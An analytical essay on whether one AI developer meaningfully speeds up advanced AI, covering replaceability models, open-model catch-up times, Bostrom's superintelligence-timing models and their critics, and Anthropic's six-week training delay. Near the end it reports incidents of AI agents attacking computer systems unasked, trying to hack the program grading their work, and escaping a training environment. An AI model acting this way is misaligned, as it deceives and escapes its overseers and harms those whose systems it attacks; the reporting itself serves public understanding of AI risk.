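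A constant monthly chance is rather unrealistic, because it means that four years of work bring a builder no closer to finishing. Suppose instead that each of the five builders finishes at a random point between month 54 and month 66. Each still takes 60 months on average, but removing one delays the first success by only 0.4 months, or about 12 days. The delay depends on how widely the finishing dates are spread, so one builder may make little difference even to a technology that takes decades to develop.

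Builders also differ in ability. Merton argued that a scientific genius does the work of a considerable number of lesser scientists, who together would eventually have made the same discoveries. Suppose that one of the five builders in the original model has four times the monthly chance of success of each of the others. Removing that builder delays the technology by 7.5 months, while removing any one of the other four delays it by only about one month.

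### When builders affect each other

The model also assumes that builders work independently, but AI developers plainly affect each other's work. One can start again with five equal builders, each of which would need 60 months alone, and change one assumption at a time by an invented amount.

| Change to the model | Wait with the fifth builder (months) | Wait without it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
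| None | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Nobody can launch before a new chip arrives in month 24 | 25.6 | 27.0 | 1.4 |
| Half of the fifth builder's capacity would pass to its rivals | 12 | 13.3 | 1.3 |
| Rivals would be 10% slower without its published results | 12 | 16.7 | 4.7 |
| Rivals work 25% faster because it has entered | 10 | 15 | 5 |

A shared bottleneck reduces the delay, because builders who are all waiting for the same chip tend to be ready by the time it arrives. If the supply of chips is fixed, the fifth builder also takes some that its rivals would have used. But the supply can grow. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the amount of new AI computing capacity installed each quarter doubles every nine months. An extra customer may encourage manufacturers to expand, which would make its long-run effect larger than if the supply were fixed.

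The delay is also shorter if some of the fifth builder's staff and capital would move to rivals. If the other four would absorb all of its capacity and use it equally well, the delay is zero.

If the fifth builder publishes its results, its absence would delay the technology more, because its work also speeds up everybody else's. The size of this effect depends on whether somebody else would soon have found the same thing. If Clancy's low rates of independent discovery for ordinary papers apply to AI, a company's minor technical papers may be harder to replace than its main product. Publication also helps laggards catch up, so a builder that publishes a lot shouldn't expect to keep a long lead.

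If an entrant makes its rivals work faster, removing it causes a longer delay, because the rivals would slow down too. This could be the largest of the four effects. Lemley suggests that the patent system may work mainly by making inventors hurry for fear that a competitor will get the dominant patent. He finds some support in the history of major inventions, though it is "far from uniform".

A first builder can also slow its rivals down. Lemley writes that the Wright brothers' aeroplane didn't work very well and that Glenn Curtiss and others soon built better ones. He says the Wrights delayed these by more than a decade with patent lawsuits. So the Wrights may have brought forward the first flight but held back useful aircraft.

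### How far behind the followers are

Researchers have measured how long one AI developer takes to match another. Most of these measurements concern open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) took each open-weight model's score on a common index and looked for the first day a publicly available proprietary model had reached it.

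On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

The 93-day figure depends partly on when in the release cycle one measures. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights became public on 4 November, and the gap then grew by a day every day because no better open-weight model appeared.

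The gap also depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026 on its index of general capability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a gap of about 4.4 months by comparing the length of the tasks that models can complete. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry from October 2026, found a wider gap in cybersecurity, where the leading open-weight model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai.

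An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, found gaps of roughly four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private ones. This may be because developers can train their models on public test questions or similar ones.

The leading proprietary developers are closer to each other. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that models from Anthropic and OpenAI shared first place on Epoch AI's index in October 2026, and that Google's best model tied with another of Anthropic's. By 11 November, Anthropic had set a new record.

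The 93 days measure how long a follower takes to catch up with the leader, which is different from how much later the technology would have arrived if the leader had never existed.

Suppose company A releases a system in January and company B matches it in April, so B's catch-up time is three months. If B copied a technique from A that it would otherwise have needed another eight months to find, then B would have finished in December without A. But if company C released a system in February that it had developed independently, the technology would have arrived only one month later without A.

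Both complications apply to Kimi. Its developers could see what the leading models could do and learn from what the leading companies had published, so they would probably have needed more than 93 days without that help. But if Anthropic had not existed, OpenAI or Google would likely have taken its place, and both are much less than 93 days behind the frontier. Some of Anthropic's staff and chips would presumably have gone to them too. Raschka notes that companies may also have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

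In the simple model, catch-up time and delay are the same, which may be why people confuse them. With five builders, the runner-up finishes 15 months after the winner on average, so removing the winner delays the technology by an average of 15 months. The two are equal only because the model's builders never copy, hire from or react to each other.

### The case of ChatGPT

The best-known dispute about acceleration concerns ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. Its model was closely related to models that OpenAI already sold to software developers, so the release added fairly little to what AI could do. But it made tens of millions of people aware of the technology, and investors and rival companies soon put far more money into it. Critics blame OpenAI for starting a race. Its defenders reply that somebody else would have released a similar chatbot before long.

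Google and Anthropic both opened chatbots to outside users in March 2023, less than four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Anthropic has said that it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and decided not to release it then. So at least one company could probably have released a similar chatbot before OpenAI did.

That is good evidence that OpenAI's technical work was replaceable, but much weaker evidence that its release of ChatGPT was. Anthropic had a chatbot but held it back, and Google had a profitable search business that a chatbot might damage. Perhaps both released chatbots in March 2023 only because ChatGPT had been so successful. If so, the four months measure how quickly they reacted, not how long the world would have waited for a chatbot without OpenAI's release.

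Choosing a different follower gives a very different number. In a comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, open models did not catch up with GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model from the same family as the original ChatGPT, until July 2024, twenty months after ChatGPT's release. They took only five more months to match the much more capable GPT-4o. The first delay was probably so long because little money was going into open models at first.

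There is no agreed estimate of how far ChatGPT brought forward more advanced AI, but we can estimate an upper limit. If another company would have released an equally striking chatbot six months later, with the same effect on investors and rivals, then everything that followed from ChatGPT's release would have been delayed by at most six months. The real delay would probably have been shorter, because researchers would have kept working in the meantime and chip factories take years to build.

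This limit doesn't hold if the later release would have caused a smaller boom. A cautious, heavily restricted launch by Google might not have alarmed anyone. Suppose the world would then have installed 20% less AI computing capacity in every quarter. If installations double every nine months, as Bogaart and colleagues report, growth makes up that shortfall in about 2.9 months (nine months times the base-2 logarithm of 1.25). Even a large and lasting loss of investment would therefore have delayed any given level of new capacity by only about three months. But if the smaller boom had also slowed growth, the delay would have become longer every year.

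Hinton's estimate of a week or two was for his research. A product that makes every rival hurry can move the date by more, even if its makers discovered very little.

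## What a few months are worth

Suppose a builder brings advanced AI forward by one month. Whether that does any good depends largely on whose lives count. Someone who counts everybody who will ever live must consider how the earlier date affects humanity's whole future, which could last millions of years. On a *person-affecting view*, outcomes matter through their effects on particular people, in this case those already alive, several million of whom die every month.

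### The whole future

In "Astronomical Waste" (2003), Bostrom argued that preventing extinction matters more than reaching the future sooner. If people could one day settle a large part of the universe, each year of delay means that enormous numbers of happy people never exist. But a year is a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years, as galaxies do, and extinction would eliminate all of it. He calculated that cutting existential risk by a single percentage point would justify a delay of more than 10 million years.

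Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, argued in 2013 that faster progress changes when humanity reaches its long-run state, but not what that state is. The economy can't keep growing at today's rate for many thousands of years, because matter and energy are limited. Once growth levels off, the people living then will hardly care whether that happened in the year 3000 or the year 3010. Faster progress helps those who live before that point, but they may be a tiny fraction of everyone who will ever live.

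Both arguments treat an earlier date as a gain, though a small one. Ord found that it can also be a loss. He writes v(t) for the value of humanity's existence at time t, measured per year. This might be the total happiness of everyone alive, but it could also include knowledge or art. The value of the whole future is the area under this curve between now and the date T when humanity comes to an end:

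**V = ∫ v(t) dt, from 0 to T**

Many economists would use a discount rate to give later years less weight, partly because people prefer good things to come soon. Ord doesn't, because he sees strong moral reasons to treat people equally whenever they live.

In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), he considers an advancement of the whole of civilisation by a period *a*, so that people at time t have the lives they would otherwise have had at time t + a. If humanity still ends on the same date, the new total is the area under the old curve from a to T + a. Humanity gains a stretch at the end and loses one at the beginning:

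**change in V = ∫ v(t) dt from T to T + a, minus ∫ v(t) dt from 0 to a**

If the end also comes earlier by *a*, the new total is the area from a to T. Nothing replaces the lost stretch:

**change in V = minus ∫ v(t) dt from 0 to a**

The table works through both cases for a civilisation that lasts five years and improves by 10 units every year.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total |
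|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 150 |
| One year ahead, same end date | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 200 |
| One year ahead, end comes a year earlier | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | – | 140 |

If the end date is fixed, being a year ahead is worth 50 units, because a year worth 60 replaces a year worth 10. If the end also comes a year earlier, the civilisation loses its first year. Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, so that the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one song fewer.

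The death of the sun would end humanity on a date that does not depend on how early progress comes. If the end came instead from nuclear war, the exhaustion of some vital resource, or an invention that kills everybody soon after its discovery, earlier progress would probably bring it forward. Ord does not try to settle which kind of ending is more likely. He thinks the problem went unnoticed because progress usually continues for ever in economists' models, so there is always more of it to bring forward.

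But a company that builds AI sooner advances only part of civilisation. If AI arrives in May instead of June, but law and safety research are only where they would have been in May anyway, the curve changes shape as well as position. Ord points out that if advancing everything is bad but advancing some parts is good, then advancing the remaining parts must be even worse than advancing everything. He suspects that the remaining parts could include technology and economic growth.

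### Hurrying through a dangerous period

The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner make the best case that speed is good for the long-term future. In "Existential Risk and Growth", which Aschenbrenner first circulated in 2020, they assume that dangerous technology already exists, so stopping progress would still leave people at risk. People may now be in a "time of perils", able to build weapons that could end civilisation but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on protecting themselves. As people grow richer, another holiday or a bigger car adds less to their lives, while staying alive is worth as much as ever, so they spend a larger share of their income on safety. Faster growth brings that spending sooner, and can reduce the total risk even if it raises the risk in the near term.

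Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. If the dangerous period lasts 50 years and each year carries a 0.2% risk of extinction, the total risk is about 9.5%. If faster growth shortens the period to 40 years, the total falls to 7.7%. That reduction of nearly two percentage points is worth far more than anything in Christiano's argument.

Suppose instead that the danger comes from 50 risky inventions, each with a 0.2% chance of killing everyone when somebody first tries it. The total risk is 9.5% again, but now speed doesn't help, because people make the same 50 attempts in fewer years. If haste raises the risk of each attempt to 0.25%, the total rises to 11.8%.

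The case for speed therefore depends on how much of the risk comes from years of exposure and how much from new inventions. Advanced AI belongs mainly with the risky inventions, though a safe version might protect people against engineered pandemics or war. Ord doubts the general argument for a similar reason. He notes that the natural risk of extinction is very low, so progress can't reduce it much, and that progress itself seems to be creating larger risks. He would be delighted if somebody could make the argument work, but he doesn't think its supporters can assume it works.

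### People who are alive now

A month can matter a great deal to someone with a terminal illness, even though long-term arguments make it look trivial. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, puts worldwide deaths at 170,000 a day, which is about 5.2 million a month.

Bringing AI forward by a month could save the people who would otherwise have died in the last month before the new treatments reached them, not the 5.2 million who die this month. For that to happen, AI has to produce treatments for most of what kills people, including old age. The treatments also have to arrive a month sooner because the AI did. If a shortage of hospitals or factories determines when patients get them, an earlier AI may save hardly anybody. Finally, the treatments have to reach people everywhere, since a therapy that only rich countries can afford would prevent far fewer deaths.

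A one-month speedup saves as many lives if the treatments arrive gradually. Suppose that after AI arrives, monthly deaths fall from 5.2 million to almost nothing over ten years. Shifting that whole decline one month earlier still saves about 5.2 million people in total, spread over the ten years. This is Ord's arithmetic applied to a falling curve instead of a rising one.

### Bostrom's risky operation

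Bostrom's paper is about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He compares building it to heart surgery on a patient who may die on the operating table but will die of the disease without the operation.

His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, around 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

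**(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40**

This holds for any x below about 97%, but that limit depends heavily on the cure for ageing. If people would live only 60 more years instead of 40, the limit drops to 33%, or to 67% if those years are also twice as good.

Hardly anyone faces a choice between now and never, so Bostrom next lets people wait while safety research reduces the danger. Each year of waiting makes the launch safer, but some people die before it happens. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400), and r the rate at which the risk declines. The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to

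**(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r)**

If safety research removes 10% of the remaining risk every year, r is about 0.105 and the threshold is 18.6%. If the risk starts below that, launching immediately is best in the model. If it starts at 20%, it takes 8.1 months to fall to the threshold.

The threshold also explains why the results favour an early launch when safety research is either very slow or very fast. Waiting is pointless if research achieves almost nothing, and the danger is soon gone if research is extremely fast, so the longest waits come at speeds in between.

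Bostrom then adds a discount rate of 3% a year. People now care less about the distant centuries they might gain, so they have less reason to gamble for them. If life after the launch is twice as good, they have more reason to hurry. Diminishing returns make them cautious again, because someone who expects to live for 1,390 years values another decade less than someone who expects to live for 30. The table gives the waits from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when safety research removes 10% of the risk each year. Each row keeps the changes from the rows above it.

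| Version of the model | Risk starts at 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life expectancy only | Launch at once | 8.1 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 3% discount rate | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
| Life twice as good afterwards | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| Diminishing returns | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

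Launching after these waits is still dangerous. In the bottom row, the risk falls from 50% to 20.6% by the model's best launch time, which leaves about a one in five chance that everyone dies.

The short waits also depend on a death rate that is much too high for the next few years. Bostrom converts an average of 40 remaining years into a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year. Among 8.3 billion people, that would mean about 208 million deaths in the coming year, but his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or 0.75% of the population. The two rates differ because much of the world's population is young, and someone expected to live another 40 years is unlikely to die in the next few.

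When the risk starts at 20%, putting 0.75% into Bostrom's formula lengthens the wait from 8.1 months to about 11 years. (Around ten years is probably closer, because the death rate among people now alive will rise as they age.) The effect is smaller in the version with discounting and a doubled quality of life, where an immediate launch becomes a wait of about 2.4 years. So the case for haste on behalf of existing people is weaker than the table suggests, at least at moderate levels of risk.

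Bostrom sums up his practical conclusion as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He would move quickly until the technology exists and then pause briefly before using it at scale, because researchers can probably learn most about safety once they have the actual system to study. In one of his scenarios, superintelligence would become possible in five years and launching it today would carry a 20% risk. If a planner could choose the speed of development and the length of the pause, the best plan would be to get the system immediately and wait 1.3 years before launching it.

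But Bostrom stresses that nobody has such a dial. A badly designed pause could, for instance, push development into secret military programmes or turn into a permanent ban. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

### What the critics dispute

The paper dismayed the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, particularly because Bostrom had done so much to make people take extinction seriously. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström objects that the calculation excludes future generations, even though many living people care about them. He also doubts that it describes what living people want for themselves. If you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, he expects they would find the question absurd rather than answer 20% or even 1%.

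Häggström adds that Bostrom never mentions consent. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a risk, though he accepts that requiring everyone to agree would amount to a ban. He also sees the restriction to existing people as a way for Bostrom to deny responsibility for a reckless conclusion by calling it merely the output of a model.

Readers of the forum LessWrong raised similar complaints in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, and Bostrom answered many of them. He said he would not endorse the person-affecting view as the whole truth, but that it might be one component of a more plausible view. He thinks complicated ethical questions are easier to handle if one studies the components separately. One reader said the surgery analogy left out the patient's wishes. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final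 decision and still benefit from an analysis of the trade-offs.

Bostrom accepted that people want their children to have happy lives, which favours waiting, but he replied that they also want this for their parents, who have less time to wait. This answer is fair if the only question is whether one's relatives live or die. It does not cover the wish for humanity to continue, and Bostrom conceded that this would need a separate analysis of existential risk, which he had left for later.

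One commenter called it "deeply sociopathic" to ignore everyone who isn't alive yet, and argued that by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, in which case humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that governments in practice give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, and that philosophers often work out what follows from a theory without believing it. The commenter answered that caring less about future people is very different from not minding if there are none, and that almost any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe, even if everyone alive went on to have a long and happy life.

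Another reader measured how much this matters by changing one assumption in the model, so that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. With a starting risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Those who wait still expect to live another 1,008 years, instead of 1,120. A fairly mild concern for posterity thus reverses the advice to hurry.

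Several commenters thought the paper left out important outcomes, such as AI leaving most people in permanent servitude, which could be worse than death, or the powerful keeping the new treatments for themselves. If only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires lived for 1,400 years, average life expectancy would hardly change. Others suggested extending life without superintelligence. Bostrom agreed that progress in anti-aging medicine would be a good reason to wait longer. He wrote that even the person-affecting view would favour a much slower, more cautious approach if people could become safe individually and collectively.

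The 97% figure caused the most trouble. Bostrom explained that he meant only that, under the stated assumptions, launching at any lower risk gives people a longer life expectancy than never launching. He did not mean that a 97% risk of extinction is acceptable. His later models give much lower thresholds. If people can wait, and research removes 10% of the risk each year, the threshold falls from 97% to 18.6%. Häggström is right that one version of the model favours an immediate launch at a 95% risk, but only if safety research makes no progress.

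Even as a claim about life expectancy, the figure has an uncomfortable implication, which another commenter drew from one of Bostrom's footnotes. The model counts only expected years of life, so it treats a 97% chance that everyone dies the same as a plan that is certain to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Most people would find that plan monstrous. If they care about humanity's survival, they should like the gamble even less, because the plan leaves survivors.

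### How much risk cancels one month

The long-term view and the person-affecting view are easier to compare if one asks how much added risk of catastrophe would cancel the benefit of having AI a month sooner. Suppose AI already carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, so people have only an 80% chance of enjoying that benefit.

If we count only people alive now and assume that AI cures nearly everything, getting it a month earlier has an 80% chance of saving 5.2 million lives, or about 4.1 million on average. A catastrophe would kill 8.3 billion. The benefit disappears if getting AI a month earlier raises the risk of catastrophe by about 1 in 2,000 (4.1 million divided by 8.3 billion).

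For the long-term future, Ord's most favourable case has a fixed end date, so humanity gets roughly one extra month at its final quality of life. If the future would otherwise last a billion years at about that quality, the extra month adds one part in 12 billion to its value. After allowing for the 20% risk, an increase in that risk of 1 in 15 billion cancels the gain.

Shortening the period of exposure to other dangers is worth more. A model on the blog of GiveWell, a charity evaluator, used a survey from a conference at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. The median participant gave humanity a 19% chance of extinction by 2100, including 5 percentage points from AI. The model assumes that safe AI would make the other risks negligible. If the remaining 14 points are spread evenly from 2015 to 2100, getting safe AI a month sooner would avoid about 0.014 percentage points of extinction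 risk.

The table adds a few variants. All the figures are rough.

| Whose lives count, and what else is true | Increase in risk that cancels one month |
|---|---|
| Everyone who will ever live; the end comes earlier too | None, as the month is already a loss |
| Everyone; fixed end in a billion years | 1 in 15 billion |
| Everyone; fixed end in a million years | 1 in 15 million |
| Everyone; AI removes the other risks in GiveWell's model | 1 in 9,000 |
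| Everyone; a much better future, discounted at 3% a year | 1 in 500 |
| People alive now; AI gives each person saved 20 more years | 1 in 6,000 |
| People alive now; AI cures ageing | 1 in 2,000 |
| The same, with Bostrom's death rate | 1 in 600 |

The row with a discount rate shows how much the difference between the views depends on patience. At 3% a year, having a wonderful future one month sooner makes it 0.25% more valuable, however long it lasts. Someone who discounts at this rate can care about every future generation and still be in more of a hurry than someone who counts only people alive now and assumes Bostrom's high death rate. Ord finds this defence of progress troubling because it justifies taking from people in the far future by counting them for less.

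To use the table, we need an estimate of how much safer AI would become in a month. If the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, one more month lowers it by about 0.18 percentage points, or 1 in 570. That is over three times the reduction needed to justify waiting for the sake of people alive now, but only just enough if we use Bostrom's death rate. If the risk is only 2%, an extra month lowers it by about 1 in 5,700, and existing people would be better off getting AI sooner.

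People who care only about those alive today need to know how large the risk is and how quickly it is falling. For people who count all future generations equally, almost any reduction in risk justifies a month's delay, unless an earlier AI would protect humanity from other dangers. Without that exception, they need to know only whether a delay would make AI safer or more dangerous.

A single builder may move the date by much less than a month. If it moves the date by a week, the lives saved and the safety research lost both shrink in proportion, so the comparison between them doesn't change. But a builder can also add risk that doesn't shrink with the change in date, for example by skipping a test and leading its rivals to skip it too. If AI cures ageing, bringing it forward by one week would save about a million existing people on average, but an increase in risk of 1 in 9,000 would be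 enough to cancel that benefit.

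## Why some months count more than others

Bostrom's simpler models assume that safety research removes the same fraction of the remaining risk every year. In practice, researchers learn much more in some months than in others. The value of a month depends on which models they can study, how soon more capable ones arrive, and whether anybody can act on the results.

In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei argues that extra time to study AI is more useful now than it was in 2023. People were already proposing a slowdown then, but he thinks it made little sense because it wasn't clear what anyone would do with the time. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (how far they behave as their developers intend) to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology.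 He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight", so he now expects a lot from an extra year or two, which would also give the public more time to decide how to use the technology.

Amodei was partly reacting to an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack into the program that graded their work. The damage was minimal, but Amodei worries that in six to twelve months a swarm like this could take over the entire internet. If he is right, these months are unusually valuable, because models already misbehave in ways that researchers can learn from but can't yet do irreparable harm.

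A pause in 2023 would have given researchers more time with weak models. It would also have delayed today's models, but without giving researchers more time to study them before the next ones arrived. A pause now gives researchers more time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones.

However, the comparison with bacteria applies only to research on the models themselves. Legislators and regulators could have used extra time in 2023. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the United States needs four to six years to produce an enforceable rule. Even in a fast case, the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, Congress took about eight months to pass the law after the Enron accounting scandal. An agency then needs money and staff before it can spend a year or two consulting on the details. This is only one commenter's estimate, but if it is roughly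 right, work begun in 2023 would have led to rules between 2027 and 2029, while work begun now will not do so until at least 2030.

Six weeks can be very useful to a company's security team, which can start work right away, but almost useless to a legislature that hasn't begun drafting a bill.

### Six weeks at the current pace

The faster models improve, the sooner safety research goes out of date. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks their improvement with the time horizon, which is the task length, in human expert time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To find it, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each of a set of tasks, then fits a curve that predicts a model's chance of success from that time (*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026)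 estimates that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. Public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours.

At that rate, *d* months of progress multiply the time horizon by

**2^(d/3.6)**

| Time that passes | Time horizon multiplies by | Starting from 27 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | 1.1 | 30 hours |
| Six weeks | 1.3 | 35 hours |
| Three months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
| One year | 10 | 270 hours |

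If every developer paused for six weeks, safety researchers would have six more weeks with 27-hour models before they had to deal with 35-hour ones.

A model with a 27-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, though it may work much faster than a person. Increasing the horizon by the same multiple isn't always equally difficult. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AIs and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

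The growth rate of the time horizons is more reliable than their lengths in hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in those times as large as the differences between individual people would change the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

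It is also unclear how well the measure applies to ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares it with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the task length estimated from METR's work was 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. Models do worst on tasks that need judgment. According to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the designs useful.

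Above all, the time horizon doesn't measure danger. A model that can complete tasks 1.3 times as long might be no more dangerous, or it might now be able to carry out a serious cyberattack.

The pace may also be increasing. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded from internal data and staff interviews that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, probably mostly because AI was helping with the research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the uncertainty range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could accelerate other developers.

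If the estimate is right, Anthropic now makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in three months in the earlier period. So a six-week delay now holds back twice as much progress as it would have then.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, notes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. On that timeline, an extra six weeks would add more than a tenth to the time remaining. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that AI will probably automate AI research sooner than he had thought. But he thinks it is a separate question whether progress would keep accelerating without more chips, since a shortage of computing power for experiments could slow it down. If it did, developers would get some extra time without anyone having to choose a delay.

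### How a leader can spend its lead

The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* uses "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a certain capability level are developed, either in one country or internationally. Pacing would change when the whole field develops such AIs. One company acting alone can shift this by no more than its *lead*.

Suppose company A can finish a powerful model in January and company B can finish a similar one in April. If A spends February and March testing its model before using it, the technology arrives two months later and A is still first. If A tests until June, B's model arrives first, in April. A can therefore delay the technology by at most three months on its own, as long as B keeps to its schedule.

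If a law delays both companies by two months, A keeps its three-month lead and can use it for more testing.

A could also widen its lead by finishing in October. If B still finishes in April, A can test for almost six months without falling behind. This is the best argument for a careful company to go fast, but it depends on B not reacting. If B copies A's work or hurries because A is ahead, and finishes in January, A's lead is three months again and everything happens three months sooner. A can avoid this problem by widening its lead without going faster, for example by keeping its methods secret. The US government does something similar for the whole American industry when it restricts China's access to advanced chips.

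A lead also does nothing for safety if the company uses it to build the next model. And if several companies are equally far along, one of them can't delay the technology much by waiting. In the simple model with five equal builders, if one stops work for six weeks, the first success comes only about eight days later on average.

### Anthropic's delay

On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January at the earliest, a delay of at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, so the model doesn't exist yet. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that Amodei denied that any safety or security incident, or credible concern about one, had caused the delay. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress on safety and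 security by January.

Anthropic is using the time to improve the model's alignment and make its weights (its trained parameters) harder to steal. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff indefinitely to alignment, security and related work. It is now moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. The company says it has found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Its own models found many of these, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post about the plan. Anthropic has also stopped the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

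ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Amodei considers a six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay could use up much or all of a typical lead. Investors didn't seem to mind the delay. Anthropic's shares, which had started trading less than two weeks earlier, rose 15.9% on the day of the news, though the rise may have had other causes.

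Anthropic will also try a waiting period. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research to make future models more capable. Its safety and security teams can use the model immediately, which gives them a two-week head start. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI models help build better models, which then help build even better ones. Amodei would like the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a qualified agency could extend.

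### Whether fourteen days is enough

Häggström wants Anthropic to stop altogether. In September he compared AI developers to someone driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. Amodei's proposal, he said, was like slowing down to 50. Now that Amodei has given numbers, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks 85 km/h would have been more accurate than 50. He supposes that Anthropic will lose control of its AI after six more generations of models. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, less than three months.

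The same calculation for the proposed legal wait gives 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of the extra year or two that Amodei hopes for.

Both totals are too high, because researchers don't stop work during the wait. They carry on with the previous model. Suppose the new model would make their research *s* times as fast. In a wait of *w* days, they do what they could have done in *w*/*s* days with the new model, so the real delay is

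**w × (1 − 1/s)**

| How much faster research is with the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 10 times | 13 days | 54 days | 81 days |

If each model makes research 1.25 times as fast as the one before, six 14-day waits delay progress by about 17 days in total, and six waits of 60 to 90 days delay it by two and a half to three and a half months. A wait has its full effect only when the newest model does almost all the research on its successor. Waits are therefore a reasonable safeguard against a sudden runaway, which is why Amodei proposes them, but a poor way to delay progress by a year.

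Amodei says Anthropic may lengthen the wait, and even a short wait keeps a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. Häggström's more basic objection is that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do too. He thinks people on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, unconditionally.

### What rivals did next

OpenAI responded on the same day with a proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by its chief executive Sam Altman, its president Greg Brockman and the company. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, explains that developers would have to show they had enough safeguards before passing each limit. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check,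 or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Neither Constantin nor Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, reports any new delay at OpenAI.

OpenAI had already slowed down twice, for its own reasons. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage in which models learn by trial and error, on the latest models it planned to release. The company also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it tested models on a smaller scale. It did this after the Hugging Face incident and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. In September, after an agent escaped from its closed training environment, OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models, "at a real competitive cost".

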